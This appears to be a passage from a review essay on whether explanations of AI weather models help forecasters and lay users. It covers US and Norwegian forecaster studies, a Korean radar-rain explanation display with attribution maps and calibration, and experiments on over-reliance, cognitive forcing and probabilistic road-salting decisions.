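Two of the remaining attributes describe what explanation methods typically produce: how each input is weighted or affects the outcome, and which information was most important to the guidance, as shown by input rankings or heatmaps, for example. Neither reached half in either setting, though forecasters may still have considered them useful.

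The forecasters wanted to see which inputs were behind a particular output. For example, Forecaster 5 noticed a supercell probability behind a line of storms, where they would not generally expect a supercell, and wanted to check whether an input that tracks rotating updrafts was responsible. Checking this requires a local explanation, such as an attribution for that one storm, rather than permutation importance.

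Forecasters wanted to learn most of the details of a model's derivation before a severe event. Forecaster 1 asked for "preseason training" on how the probabilities are derived, rather than something to consult on the day. Forecaster 9 was happy to learn as much as possible, "but obviously not in a warning scenario". Forecaster 12 sometimes wanted to know more about what goes into a product, but said there is too little time during high-impact events.

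Flora and colleagues believe that forecasters need to see, in real time, why a model gave its output if they are to trust it. The survey only partly supports this. At least half the forecasters considered it essential to see a forecast's inputs while on duty, but they also wanted to compare the forecast with observations and other guidance. These comparisons help a forecaster judge whether the forecast is going wrong without explaining the model's internal calculation.

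### Trust before and after reading about the model

The interviews lasted about an hour and a half. Nine forecasters saw the storm-type model and seven saw the hail model, and all thought aloud as they read. After one slide of background, they rated the model's trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10. They then opened six virtual sticky notes, four of which covered the technique, the training, the verification and the developers. They placed each note under "decrease", "no impact" or "increase", then rated the model again.

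Initial ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three forecasters who saw the hail model declined to rate it because they had too little information. Forecaster 10 gave the storm-type model an 8 because its output matched their understanding of how the storms would develop. That was a high rating to base on an example and a short description. The agreement was some evidence for the model, but it couldn't show how often the model is right when a forecaster expects something else.

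Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. The verification note raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters, more than any other note that all of them read. The note on the technique raised it for 13, and the notes on training and on the developers for 11 each. Hardly any note lowered trust. The models may have deserved more trust than the first slide suggested, or reading more about any model may raise trust in it. The study can't separate these explanations because no forecaster reviewed a deliberately poor model.

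A model's track record also needs explaining. Two forecasters felt they lacked the information to interpret the verification statistics. Forecaster 8 read the hail results correctly but doubted that reading, because the model did well on low-probability events and guidance usually doesn't. The label "AI" seems to have mattered less. Cains and colleagues found no meaningful difference in these results between forecasters whose materials mentioned AI and those whose materials mentioned only "new guidance".

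### Performance or understanding

Two of the forecasters seem to disagree about black boxes. Forecaster 3 would adopt a model if it performed well, saying "I don't need to know what was in it". Forecaster 2 said "I don't trust black boxes" and would need to understand a model and see it in action before believing in it.

Both forecasters want to see the model perform, so their views are closer than they sound. Forecaster 2 also wants to understand it, but mainly at the start. Once Forecaster 2 trusts a model, they need to know little more than whether it is very sensitive to a variable such as dewpoint, a measure of moisture. After reading all the notes, Forecaster 2 gave the hail model an 8 and still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further.

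Forecaster 3's position is reasonable when a model has a long record in similar conditions, but weaker when the conditions are rare or the model has changed. Developers had trained the storm-type network on output from one physical model, WRF, and then applied it to another, HRRR. When the nine forecasters learned this, two trusted the network less, four trusted it more and three did not change their view. The two who became more cautious had a good reason, since a record earned with WRF may not carry over to HRRR, and a forecaster who knew only that record would have had no reason to ask whether it did.

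A forecaster's own experience cannot replace a systematic record. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten unrelated storms a 30% chance of hail each. There is about a 15% chance that at most one produces hail, and about a 15% chance that five or more do. So about 30% of forecasters who each watched ten such storms would see one of these results, and many would wrongly conclude that the model was badly calibrated.

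### Norway and Britain

Norwegian forecasters also rely heavily on experience. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 50 duty forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. Their most important source of knowledge about a model was what they had seen of it on shift, and they also learned from colleagues. They rated the forecasts of different weather phenomena by placing notes on a board, and on 81% of the notes they indicated that they were confident in their rating.

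In Bergen and Oslo, the organisers asked forecasters what it would take for them to trust AI forecasts as much as physical ones. Forecasters wanted the AI models to do at least as well on the same standard verification, and to see case studies of extreme weather. They also asked to use both kinds of model side by side for at least 6 to 12 months. A trial of that length would cover a wide range of weather but might not include a record storm, so the case studies would still be needed.

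The Norwegian forecasters also wanted transparency. They asked what data a model had been trained on, whether those data included extremes, and whether the forecasts were physically consistent. Remes and colleagues connect these requests with explainability, but developers could meet most of them with good documentation and checks on the output, without calculating attributions.

One forecaster wished for a way "to look up weather situations" while on shift and see how the models had performed in similar cases. This tool would give direct evidence about whether tonight's forecast is likely to be right. The more closely past cases have to resemble tonight's, the fewer there are, so a display should give the number of cases along with the score.

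The workshops' format may have encouraged requests for verification. Each opened with presentations on verification methods and recent results, and model developers and verification scientists facilitated them. The US study eases this concern somewhat, because its forecasters also ranked verification highly in a survey they completed before the interviews.

*AI in weather science* describes a continuing role for Met Office meteorologists in validating and issuing forecasts, analysing output and understanding uncertainties. In *Beyond the forecast* (2026), Steve Ramsdale, a senior operational meteorologist there, considers how human expertise relates to AI capability. In the Science Museum's *rain in five minutes*, he objected that AI lacks "explainability" and wanted to be able to trust AI models as much as physical ones. Explanation matters more to trust in his remarks than it did in the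 US survey. But few forecasters can follow a physical model's full calculation either, so some of their trust in it presumably comes from long use.

### Preferences are not decisions

Sixteen interviews can show a range of needs but not how common each one is among US forecasters. The Norwegian sample was larger, but its evidence comes from short notes and group discussions at a single weather service. Neither study measured whether the information forecasters requested improved forecasts or warnings.

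Forecasters' stated preferences may not predict what they use or what influences them. A forecaster who considers heatmaps inessential might still be swayed by one during a shift, and another who asks for a list of failure modes might never open it during a tornado outbreak. Cains and colleagues acknowledge that intentions and behaviour can differ. They propose observing forecasters in real training sessions or on duty, and studying what they do when an explanation contradicts their physical understanding of the storm. Researchers in Korea have gone on to build an explanation display with forecasters, but the clearest measurements of how explanations change decisions come from experiments with lay people.

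## Korean rainfall forecasts: an explanation display built with forecasters

The Korea Meteorological Administration (KMA) has given the public hourly rain forecasts for the next six hours since 2015, and updates them every ten minutes, according to *Very Short-Range Precipitation Forecast in Korea Meteorological Administration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Forecasters working at that pace have little time to study a model. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2023), Kim, Choi and colleagues describe a display they built to explain one such model. They started from what forecasters wanted to know, then asked four forecasters whether they would use the display.

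The model, UNet2, comes from the National Institute of Meteorological Sciences (NIMS), the KMA's research institute. Its inputs are seven radar images from the past hour, latitude, longitude and the date. For every pixel, it forecasts one of three categories of rain (under 1 mm an hour, 1 to 10 mm, or over 10 mm) for each of the next six hours. Its F1 score for heavy rain, where 1 is perfect, falls from 0.604 for forecasts one hour ahead to 0.126 for six hours ahead.

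### Three requests

Between April 2022 and April 2023, the researchers held sixteen online meetings with NIMS and three consultations with outside experts. They started with a bank of questions users commonly ask about AI systems and ended with three requests.

| Request | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's performance in each type of rainfall | Deciding whether to use the model in the present situation | A second network identifies the type, and the display shows the model's record for it |
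| The reasons for an output | Finding early signs of growing storm cells, so as to watch those places more closely | Attribution map |
| Confidence in the output at each place | Judging how far to rely on the forecast there | Calibrated probability |

Only the request for reasons is about what the model computed, and even with that request, the forecasters also hoped to find where in the atmosphere a storm would develop. An attribution map shows which pixels the model relied on, and these are the right places to watch only if the model has learned the right precursors.

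For the first request, the second network sorts each situation into one of five rainfall types familiar to Korean forecasters, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm, or into "no rain". It was right 93% of the time. When it is wrong, the forecaster sees the record for the wrong kind of weather. For forecasts one hour ahead, UNet2 did best on cyclones that bring rain inland, but the 2020 labelled data contained only 24 examples, so data from another year might change the ranking.

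The panel also averages the scores for rain above 1 mm and above 10 mm an hour. UNet2's overall F1 scores at six hours are 0.462 and 0.126, which would average 0.294. A forecaster worried about flash floods would need to see the score for heavier rain, 0.126, separately.

### Choosing a method by deletion

Kim and colleagues used a *deletion test* to choose an attribution method for the second request. They ranked the parts of the radar input by attribution, removed the highest-ranked few per cent, reran the model and measured how much its performance fell, then repeated the process with more of the input removed. Suppose the model scores 0.80 on the full image. If removing method A's top-ranked patch cuts the score to 0.40, while removing method B's cuts it only to 0.70, the model depends more on A's patch. A good ranking therefore produces a steep early drop. Integrated gradients, which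 averages the model's slopes between a baseline and the actual input, produced the steepest drop.

As in other tests that alter a model's inputs, some of the drop may occur because the altered image is strange, showing, for example, a storm with a dry hole in it.

This version of the test also measures the forecast's accuracy, although the map is supposed to explain the forecast whether or not it is accurate. Suppose a false radar echo leads the model to forecast heavy rain. A faithful map would rank the echo first, but removing the echo would improve the forecast, so the map would score worse on the test. Such cases may hardly affect the average if most forecasts are good, but they are when an operator most needs the map to be faithful.

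### The edge of the radar's range

The outside experts then looked at maps for cases of extreme rain in 2020. In one case, storms along a monsoon front were moving from west to east, and the map highlighted the edge of the radar's range. The experts judged this to be an artifact, most likely caused by storms arriving from beyond that range.

The map may still have been faithful to the model. When rain is coming in from outside, the radar first detects it at the edge, and a model that receives only radar has little other information to use. The highlighted edge is a good reason for a forecaster to check a satellite image for what is following the rain, though it doesn't show where the storm began.

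Another map highlighted an area along the Taebaek mountains, where moist air from the seas on either side of the peninsula was converging and rising. The experts recognised this mechanism. But UNet2 had no wind or humidity data, so the map can show only that the model relied on radar echoes there. The researchers had also picked cases with recognisable dynamics, which made it more likely that the highlighted areas would match a mechanism the experts knew.

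Kim and colleagues got a more useful result by averaging the attribution maps from 75 cases to find how far away rain can be and still affect the forecast at a given pixel. UNet2's design limits this distance to about 200 km. In practice, the inputs that mattered lay within about 150 km, with more of them to the west, where most of Korea's weather comes from.

Rain moving at 60 km/h covers 150 km in two and a half hours, so three hours or more ahead, the rain that will reach a town may still be outside the area that influences the town's forecast. The researchers suggest that UNet2's forecasts may then be guesses. At 30 km/h the same distance takes five hours, so the limit depends on how fast the storm is moving. A forecaster could learn this once, in training, and apply it on every shift without having to read a heat map during a storm. US forecasters wanted to know about this sort of failure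 mode.

### Correcting the model's confidence

For the third request, the display needed a trustworthy probability at each pixel. UNet2 produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for each of the three categories, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Networks trained in the usual way tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. *Temperature scaling* corrects this by dividing every logit by a number *T*, the temperature:

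$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z*ₖ is the logit for category *k* and *p*ₖ is its probability. Suppose the logits are 3 for heavy rain, 1 for light rain and 0 for no rain. With *T* = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. With *T* = 2, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. Heavy rain is still the most probable category, so the forecast stays the same and only the stated confidence changes.

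Developers choose the *T* that minimises the average of −log *p* over past forecasts, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the category that occurred. This penalty grows quickly when *p* is low. Kim and colleagues used a local version, in which a small network calculates a separate *T* for every pixel from the logits and the radar image. This version can lower the confidence a lot in one part of the map and hardly at all in another.

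They measured the improvement by the *expected calibration error*. This measure groups pixels by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct forecasts in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pixels:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

Suppose the model's confidence averages 90% on 60 of 100 pixels, and it is right on 80% of them. On the other 40, its confidence averages 60% and it is right on 55%. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

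| Hours ahead | Error before scaling | Error after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.290 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.003 |

Before scaling, the model's confidence in its six-hour forecasts was off by 32 points on average, enough to badly mislead a forecaster who relied on it. Scaling reduced the error at every lead time. It nearly eliminated the six-hour error but left an error of almost 17 points at four hours, and Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. They estimated the errors from random samples of pixels, so the third decimal place probably means little. Scaling can't change which category the model chooses, so the six-hour forecast of heavy rain is as poor as before.

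The panel shows confidence only for the chosen category. If the model gives 45% to light rain, 40% to heavy rain and 15% to no rain, the forecaster sees light rain with 45% confidence. Someone deciding whether to issue a flood warning needs the 40%, but the calibration error doesn't measure how reliable such probabilities are. It also averages over all pixels, most of which are usually dry, so it can be low even if calibration is poor in heavy rain.

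### Four forecasters and three prototypes

Four KMA forecasters rated three prototypes on five-point scales. Prototype A showed only the forecast, and Prototype B added the three panels. Prototype C simplified the reasons panel and added weather maps of data that UNet2 doesn't use, so that forecasters could check the forecast independently.

Forecasters trusted the forecast more with B and C than with A. When they rated the panels separately, they found that the performance and confidence panels raised their trust somewhat, but that the reasons panel was hard to understand. They thought they were unlikely to use the reasons or confidence panel in practice, because both took effort to read and they often have to decide quickly. They also wanted the display linked to the systems they already use.

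The complaint about the reasons panel suggests a weakness in the usual way of choosing explanations. Integrated gradients had scored best on the deletion test, but Kim and colleagues accept that a faithful map can still be hard for experts to interpret. They suggest measuring an explanation's complexity as well as its faithfulness. However, a simpler map might leave out something the model relies on, so improving one measure could worsen the other.

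The researchers conclude that explanations increase "decision utility and user trust", but they collected ratings without observing any decisions. There were only four people, so a one-point change in one forecaster's answer moves the average by a quarter of a point. The researchers also did not test a panel with irrelevant explanations, which might have raised trust just as much.

Even a large, reliable rise in trust would not show that decisions had improved. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a good decision means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

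| Display | Right forecasts followed (of 70) | Wrong forecasts followed (of 30) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Panel that makes every forecast more convincing | 66 | 27 | 69 |
| Panel that helps to spot wrong forecasts | 66 | 9 | 87 |

The forecaster follows the model 93 times instead of 75 with the convincing panel and makes worse decisions, but still follows it 75 times with the helpful panel and makes far better ones. A survey question about trust would probably favour the convincing panel. To tell the panels apart, researchers have to include wrong forecasts and record what people do with them.

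### Similar storms and familiar names

A companion paper, *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), replaces the heat map with past cases and the names of weather mechanisms. Given a radar image, this display finds three earlier storms that the forecast model represents similarly. For the current storm and each earlier one, it lists the five most probable mechanisms, such as a typhoon or a stationary front.

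The search uses another version of the radar model, with eight categories of rain. The researchers separated the rain areas in each image and took the activations for each area from the network's most compressed layer. Two storms count as similar if their activations are close. To name the mechanisms, the researchers used 7,343 labelled examples, many from reports that forecasters had written after the event. For each of 63 mechanisms, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations alone whether that mechanism is present.

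For a long east–west band of heavy summer rain, the search returned three similar bands. The probes linked them to a stationary front and the edge of the North Pacific High, which together bring much of Korea's summer rain. A forecaster can read this explanation faster than a heat map.

The display makes the names look more reliable than they are. The probes were correct about 77% of the time on average, and with 63 of them applied to every storm, some wrong names are likely to reach the top five. On average, fewer than half of the three retrieved storms had the same labelled mechanism as the storm they were retrieved for.

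A correctly named mechanism may also have little effect on the forecast. Kim and colleagues tested this by shifting the network's activations in the direction associated with a mechanism and rerunning the rest of the network. In one case, strengthening "easterlies rainfall" enlarged the area of rain above 5 mm an hour. But the forecast changed little when they shifted the activations toward "convectional" or "development", although both processes are central to how rain forms. The researchers suspect that their examples of these two came from too many different stages of a storm's life.

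The most worrying case is a radar error called the *bright band*, in which melting snow reflects radar strongly and makes the rain below look heavier than it is. The labels did not include this error, and the probes tended to classify it as convection with almost 100% probability. Kim and colleagues propose using such near-certainty as a sign that the model may be forecasting too much rain. That could help a developer who already suspects a radar fault. But a real convective storm could get the same confident label, and a forecaster on duty who saw "convection" beside a forecast of heavy rain would have one more reason to believe a false alarm.

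The new display probably resolves the complaint that the reasons were hard to read, but the researchers haven't reported testing it with forecasters on a shift. The display also doesn't show how accurate the model's forecasts were for the three earlier storms, which the Norwegian forecaster wanted to look up. Even if it did, three storms would be too few to judge by, and perhaps only one of them was of the right kind.

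### Use at the KMA

Kim and colleagues describe the display of similar cases as "ready-to-deploy" on the KMA's internal network. *Incorporating AI/ML into Weather Forecasting* (Lee and Cho, 2025) lists a search for similar cases and interpretable AI among the needs forecasters reported, and the agency's plan for 2025 to 2027 also includes interpretable AI. Forecasters do not appear to have tested either display on duty since.

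The forecast models have advanced faster than the explanation display. Forecasters at the Korea Meteorological Administration (KMA) began trying out a new radar model, NowAlpha, in February 2025. The agency's yearbook, *2025 기상연감* (2026), records that the KMA's own AI rain model went into regular operation that year and improved forecasts up to six hours ahead. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Excels at Calculations, but Struggles with Physical Interpretation of Weather* (2025) reports that NowAlpha produces a forecast in under 40 seconds from two hours of data from ten radars, and that the KMA "is introducing" explainable AI. *Enhanced AI-Based Growth and Decay Rate Estimation for Radar Precipitation Nowcasting* (Ko, Kim and Nam, 2026) reports that another radar system, which uses AI to estimate how fast rain is growing or decaying, has also entered operation after a trial.

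Unlike UNet2, NowAlpha compresses radar images into codes and forecasts from those codes. Developers would have to measure its effective range, fit new temperatures and train new probes before either display could explain it. They might have to repeat some of that work even if the model doesn't change, because Lee and Cho report drift in NowAlpha associated with an upgrade to the radar's quality control.

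## Experiments with lay users: do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

The Korean forecasters rated their display, but nobody recorded what they did when a forecast was wrong. Researchers can record this in experiments with lay volunteers recruited online. They decide in advance which predictions will be wrong, show explanations to only some of the volunteers, and count how often each group follows a wrong prediction. The tasks involve house prices, beer reviews, meals and mazes rather than storms, so the results are evidence about how people treat a machine's advice in general.

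### What counts as useful

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 user studies of explanations. Common measures in this field include satisfaction, trust, understanding and task performance. Researchers normally measure satisfaction and trust with a questionnaire. One test of understanding is *simulatability*, or how well a person can predict the model's output given its explanation. Task performance is usually the accuracy of the person's final decision.

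Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* is following the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. If a model predicts each night whether a road will flood and is right on 80 nights out of 100, people can over-rely on it on the 20 nights it is wrong and under-rely on it on the other 80.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
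|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Nights in agreement with the model (of 100) | 72 | 84 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 64 + 12 = 76 | 70 + 6 = 76 |

The explanation makes people agree with the model on 12 more nights, but the model is wrong on six of them. Over-reliance rises from 40% to 70%, under-reliance falls from 20% to 12.5%, and accuracy stays the same. If the six new errors are missed floods and the six new successes are avoided false alarms, the town is worse off.

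The same explanation would look like a success with a better model. If the model were right on 95 nights and people followed it at the same rates, their correct decisions would rise from 79 to about 85, although they would still be worse at spotting its errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that many early studies that favoured explanations had this weakness. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with an AI and its explanations 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so anything that persuaded people to copy the AI would have helped them.

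### A transparent formula for house prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a price from each apartment's features. Some saw the formula, including how many dollars it added for each feature, and others saw only the resulting price. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment.

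In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the sale prices of twelve test apartments, some without a model. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's output. Compared with people who had the eight-feature model without its formula, they reported slightly more confidence in the model, but their own estimates for the ten ordinary apartments were no closer to the model's predictions. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction instead of adjusting it.

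The last two apartments tested whether people could catch an error. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it greatly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have noticed this, but their estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people who didn't see it. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model estimated the price best, and people who saw a formula did worst.

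A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the United States, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula were no longer at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's figures had distracted people from the odd apartments. To test this, they recruited another 800 people and warned some of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the price further, and among those who were warned, seeing the formula made no detectable difference.

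For a forecaster, the equivalent would be an alert for an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the model's training data. Such an alert describes tonight's weather rather than how the model made its prediction. The experimenters knew which apartments were odd, but a weather centre would need an automatic detector, and forecasters might learn to ignore it if false alarms were frequent.

### Confidence with and without reasons

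Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test than the one with fake hotel reviews, so they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 recruits either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, which the researchers had calibrated on past cases for the reviews. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a test question.

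On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, and people who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. With about 100 people in each group, that one-point difference could be due to chance, but given the spread of scores, the explanation is unlikely to have raised accuracy by even one point. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

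Bansal and colleagues analyzed the AI's right and wrong answers separately and found the same pattern as in the flood table. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and law questions when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help.

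The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers, either always or only when the AI was unsure. Neither version worked better than showing only the AI's confidence, even when a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand. But people liked the hand-picked phrases. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

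### Making people think first

People may accept bad advice because they see it before they have thought about the problem. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of cases. Two displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick decisions. One made people choose an ingredient before seeing the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked to request it.

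| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Without help, people were right about roughly half of the meals the AI got wrong. With an immediate explanation, they were right about almost none of them, even though the main ingredient was missing from the displayed list of ingredients the AI had recognised. Cognitive forcing raised accuracy on these meals by 19 points, recovering part of the loss. Because they made up a quarter of all meals, overall accuracy should have risen by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1, which suggests that cognitive forcing also made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right.

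The more people trusted the AI and liked the display, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. With forcing, the rate of completely correct replacements on the AI's wrong cases rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so their results can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanation and how much from the suggestion itself.

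### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. A person can accept the answer, work it out alone or check it with the help of the explanation. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile when

$$\text{cost of checking}<P(\text{model is wrong})\times\text{loss from a missed error}$$

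If the model is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer pays 50 cents, a check that catches every error is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. If a correct answer pays 1 cent, the check is worth only a fifth of a cent, and a sensible person may not bother. Explanations can help by making checking easier. But reading an explanation of a beer review takes about as much effort as reading the review, so it doesn't make checking easier.

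The researchers tested this account with 731 people and a simulated AI that recommended one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. The explanation drew the path to the recommended exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Drawing the path had no detectable effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. Writing out the same path as "left, up, right" was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it themselves. Raising the payment for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

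This is the best evidence that an explanation alone can help people catch errors, but a maze path is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, and anyone can check this on the spot. A map showing that a flood forecast relied on upstream humidity doesn't prove whether the river will flood, even if the map is faithful to the model. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path, whereas a real model can be wrong for reasons that look sensible.

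The closest equivalent in forecasting is an explanation that points to something the operator can check before the event, such as a gauge reading or a band of rain on radar. The experiment suggests putting the reading or radar image next to the forecast, so the operator can check it in seconds.

### What the larger syntheses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations from the AI nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

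Relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the analysis, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, duty forecasters may use explanations better than these volunteers did, but only trials with professionals can settle that.

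Explanations could matter in some tasks even if their average effect is near zero. If they help in large mazes and do harm on beer reviews, for example, the effects can cancel out. The analysis also compares experiments that differ in many ways besides the explanation.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, though, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). Explanations could also produce such gains by persuading people to follow the AI when it is the better of the two, as in the flood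 example with 95 correct nights. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar benefit when the comparison is with the better of the two. They call the analysis exploratory, and they didn't correct for the number of factors they tested.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, give a more hopeful account. They rechecked the studies in the 2024 analysis for whether people were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, from 148 results). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, from 24 results), though the uncertainty range runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

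People probably need feedback to learn which explanations go with errors, but none of the experimenters varied the feedback itself, and a good result with both feedback and explanations doesn't show that the explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and their volunteers did better with the AI than the volunteers or the AI did alone, but they did just as well when the AI gave no explanations. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should be most useful for ordinary rain, where a forecaster finds out the next day whether the model was right, and least useful for a record flood.

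In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 179 people decide on loan applications before and after seeing one of three styles of explanation. They told some people that the AI was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate. Both the stated accuracy and the style had significant effects. But the design limits what the experiment can show, because each person saw only four predictions and two of them were wrong. The AI's actual accuracy was therefore 50%, lower than either group had been told.

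### Salting the roads

Psychologists who study weather decisions have tested probabilities more often than explanations. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked volunteers to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Salting used part of a virtual budget, and not salting before a freeze brought a penalty. According to *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, a later study that borrowed the task, people who saw the chance of freezing made more accurate decisions, and trusted the forecast more, than people who saw only the expected low temperature.

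This result was not certain in advance. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, which describes three salting experiments of 120 trials each, mentions the worry that stating the uncertainty would make people reluctant to act. That would be a problem in severe weather, when people often need to act even though the probability is low.

*Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) uses another version of the task, in which salting costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $3,000. Calculated as for the flood barriers, the threshold for salting is about a 33% chance of a freeze. Two nights could both have a forecast low of 34°F, but a 10% chance of a freeze on one and 40% on the other. Salting would be worth the cost only on the second night, and people would need the probability to tell the two nights apart.

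| Choice | Expected cost, 10% night | Expected cost, 40% night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never salt | $300 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Salt both nights | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Salt only the 40% night | $300 | $1,000 | $1,300 |

Someone who sees only "34°F" can't tell the nights apart, so they can't reliably choose the cheapest option. An explanation of the temperature forecast wouldn't give them the missing number either.

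*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) proves that, on average, a farmer does at least as well with the probabilities of each outcome as with a single forecast, because the farmer can always ignore the extra detail. The proof assumes that people make the best use of what they know. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports that real people's decisions fall short of the best possible ones but come closer when they are given probabilities.

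The probabilities also have to be right. If it freezes on 40% of the nights forecast to have a 10% chance of freezing, a manager who leaves the roads unsalted expects to lose $300 a night but loses $1,200 on average. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes checking for this directly by comparing the costs users expect from a forecast with the costs they incur. It calls agreement between the two *decision calibration*.

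### A probability or a reason

None of these researchers gave one group a probability and another group a reason for the same weather forecast. Bansal and colleagues came closest, and found that adding a reason to a calibrated confidence score brought no measurable gain. But confidence scores don't always help. Buçinca and colleagues added one to an explanation whenever the AI was unsure, and found no significant improvement. In the 2024 synthesis, confidence scores made no more difference than explanations did.

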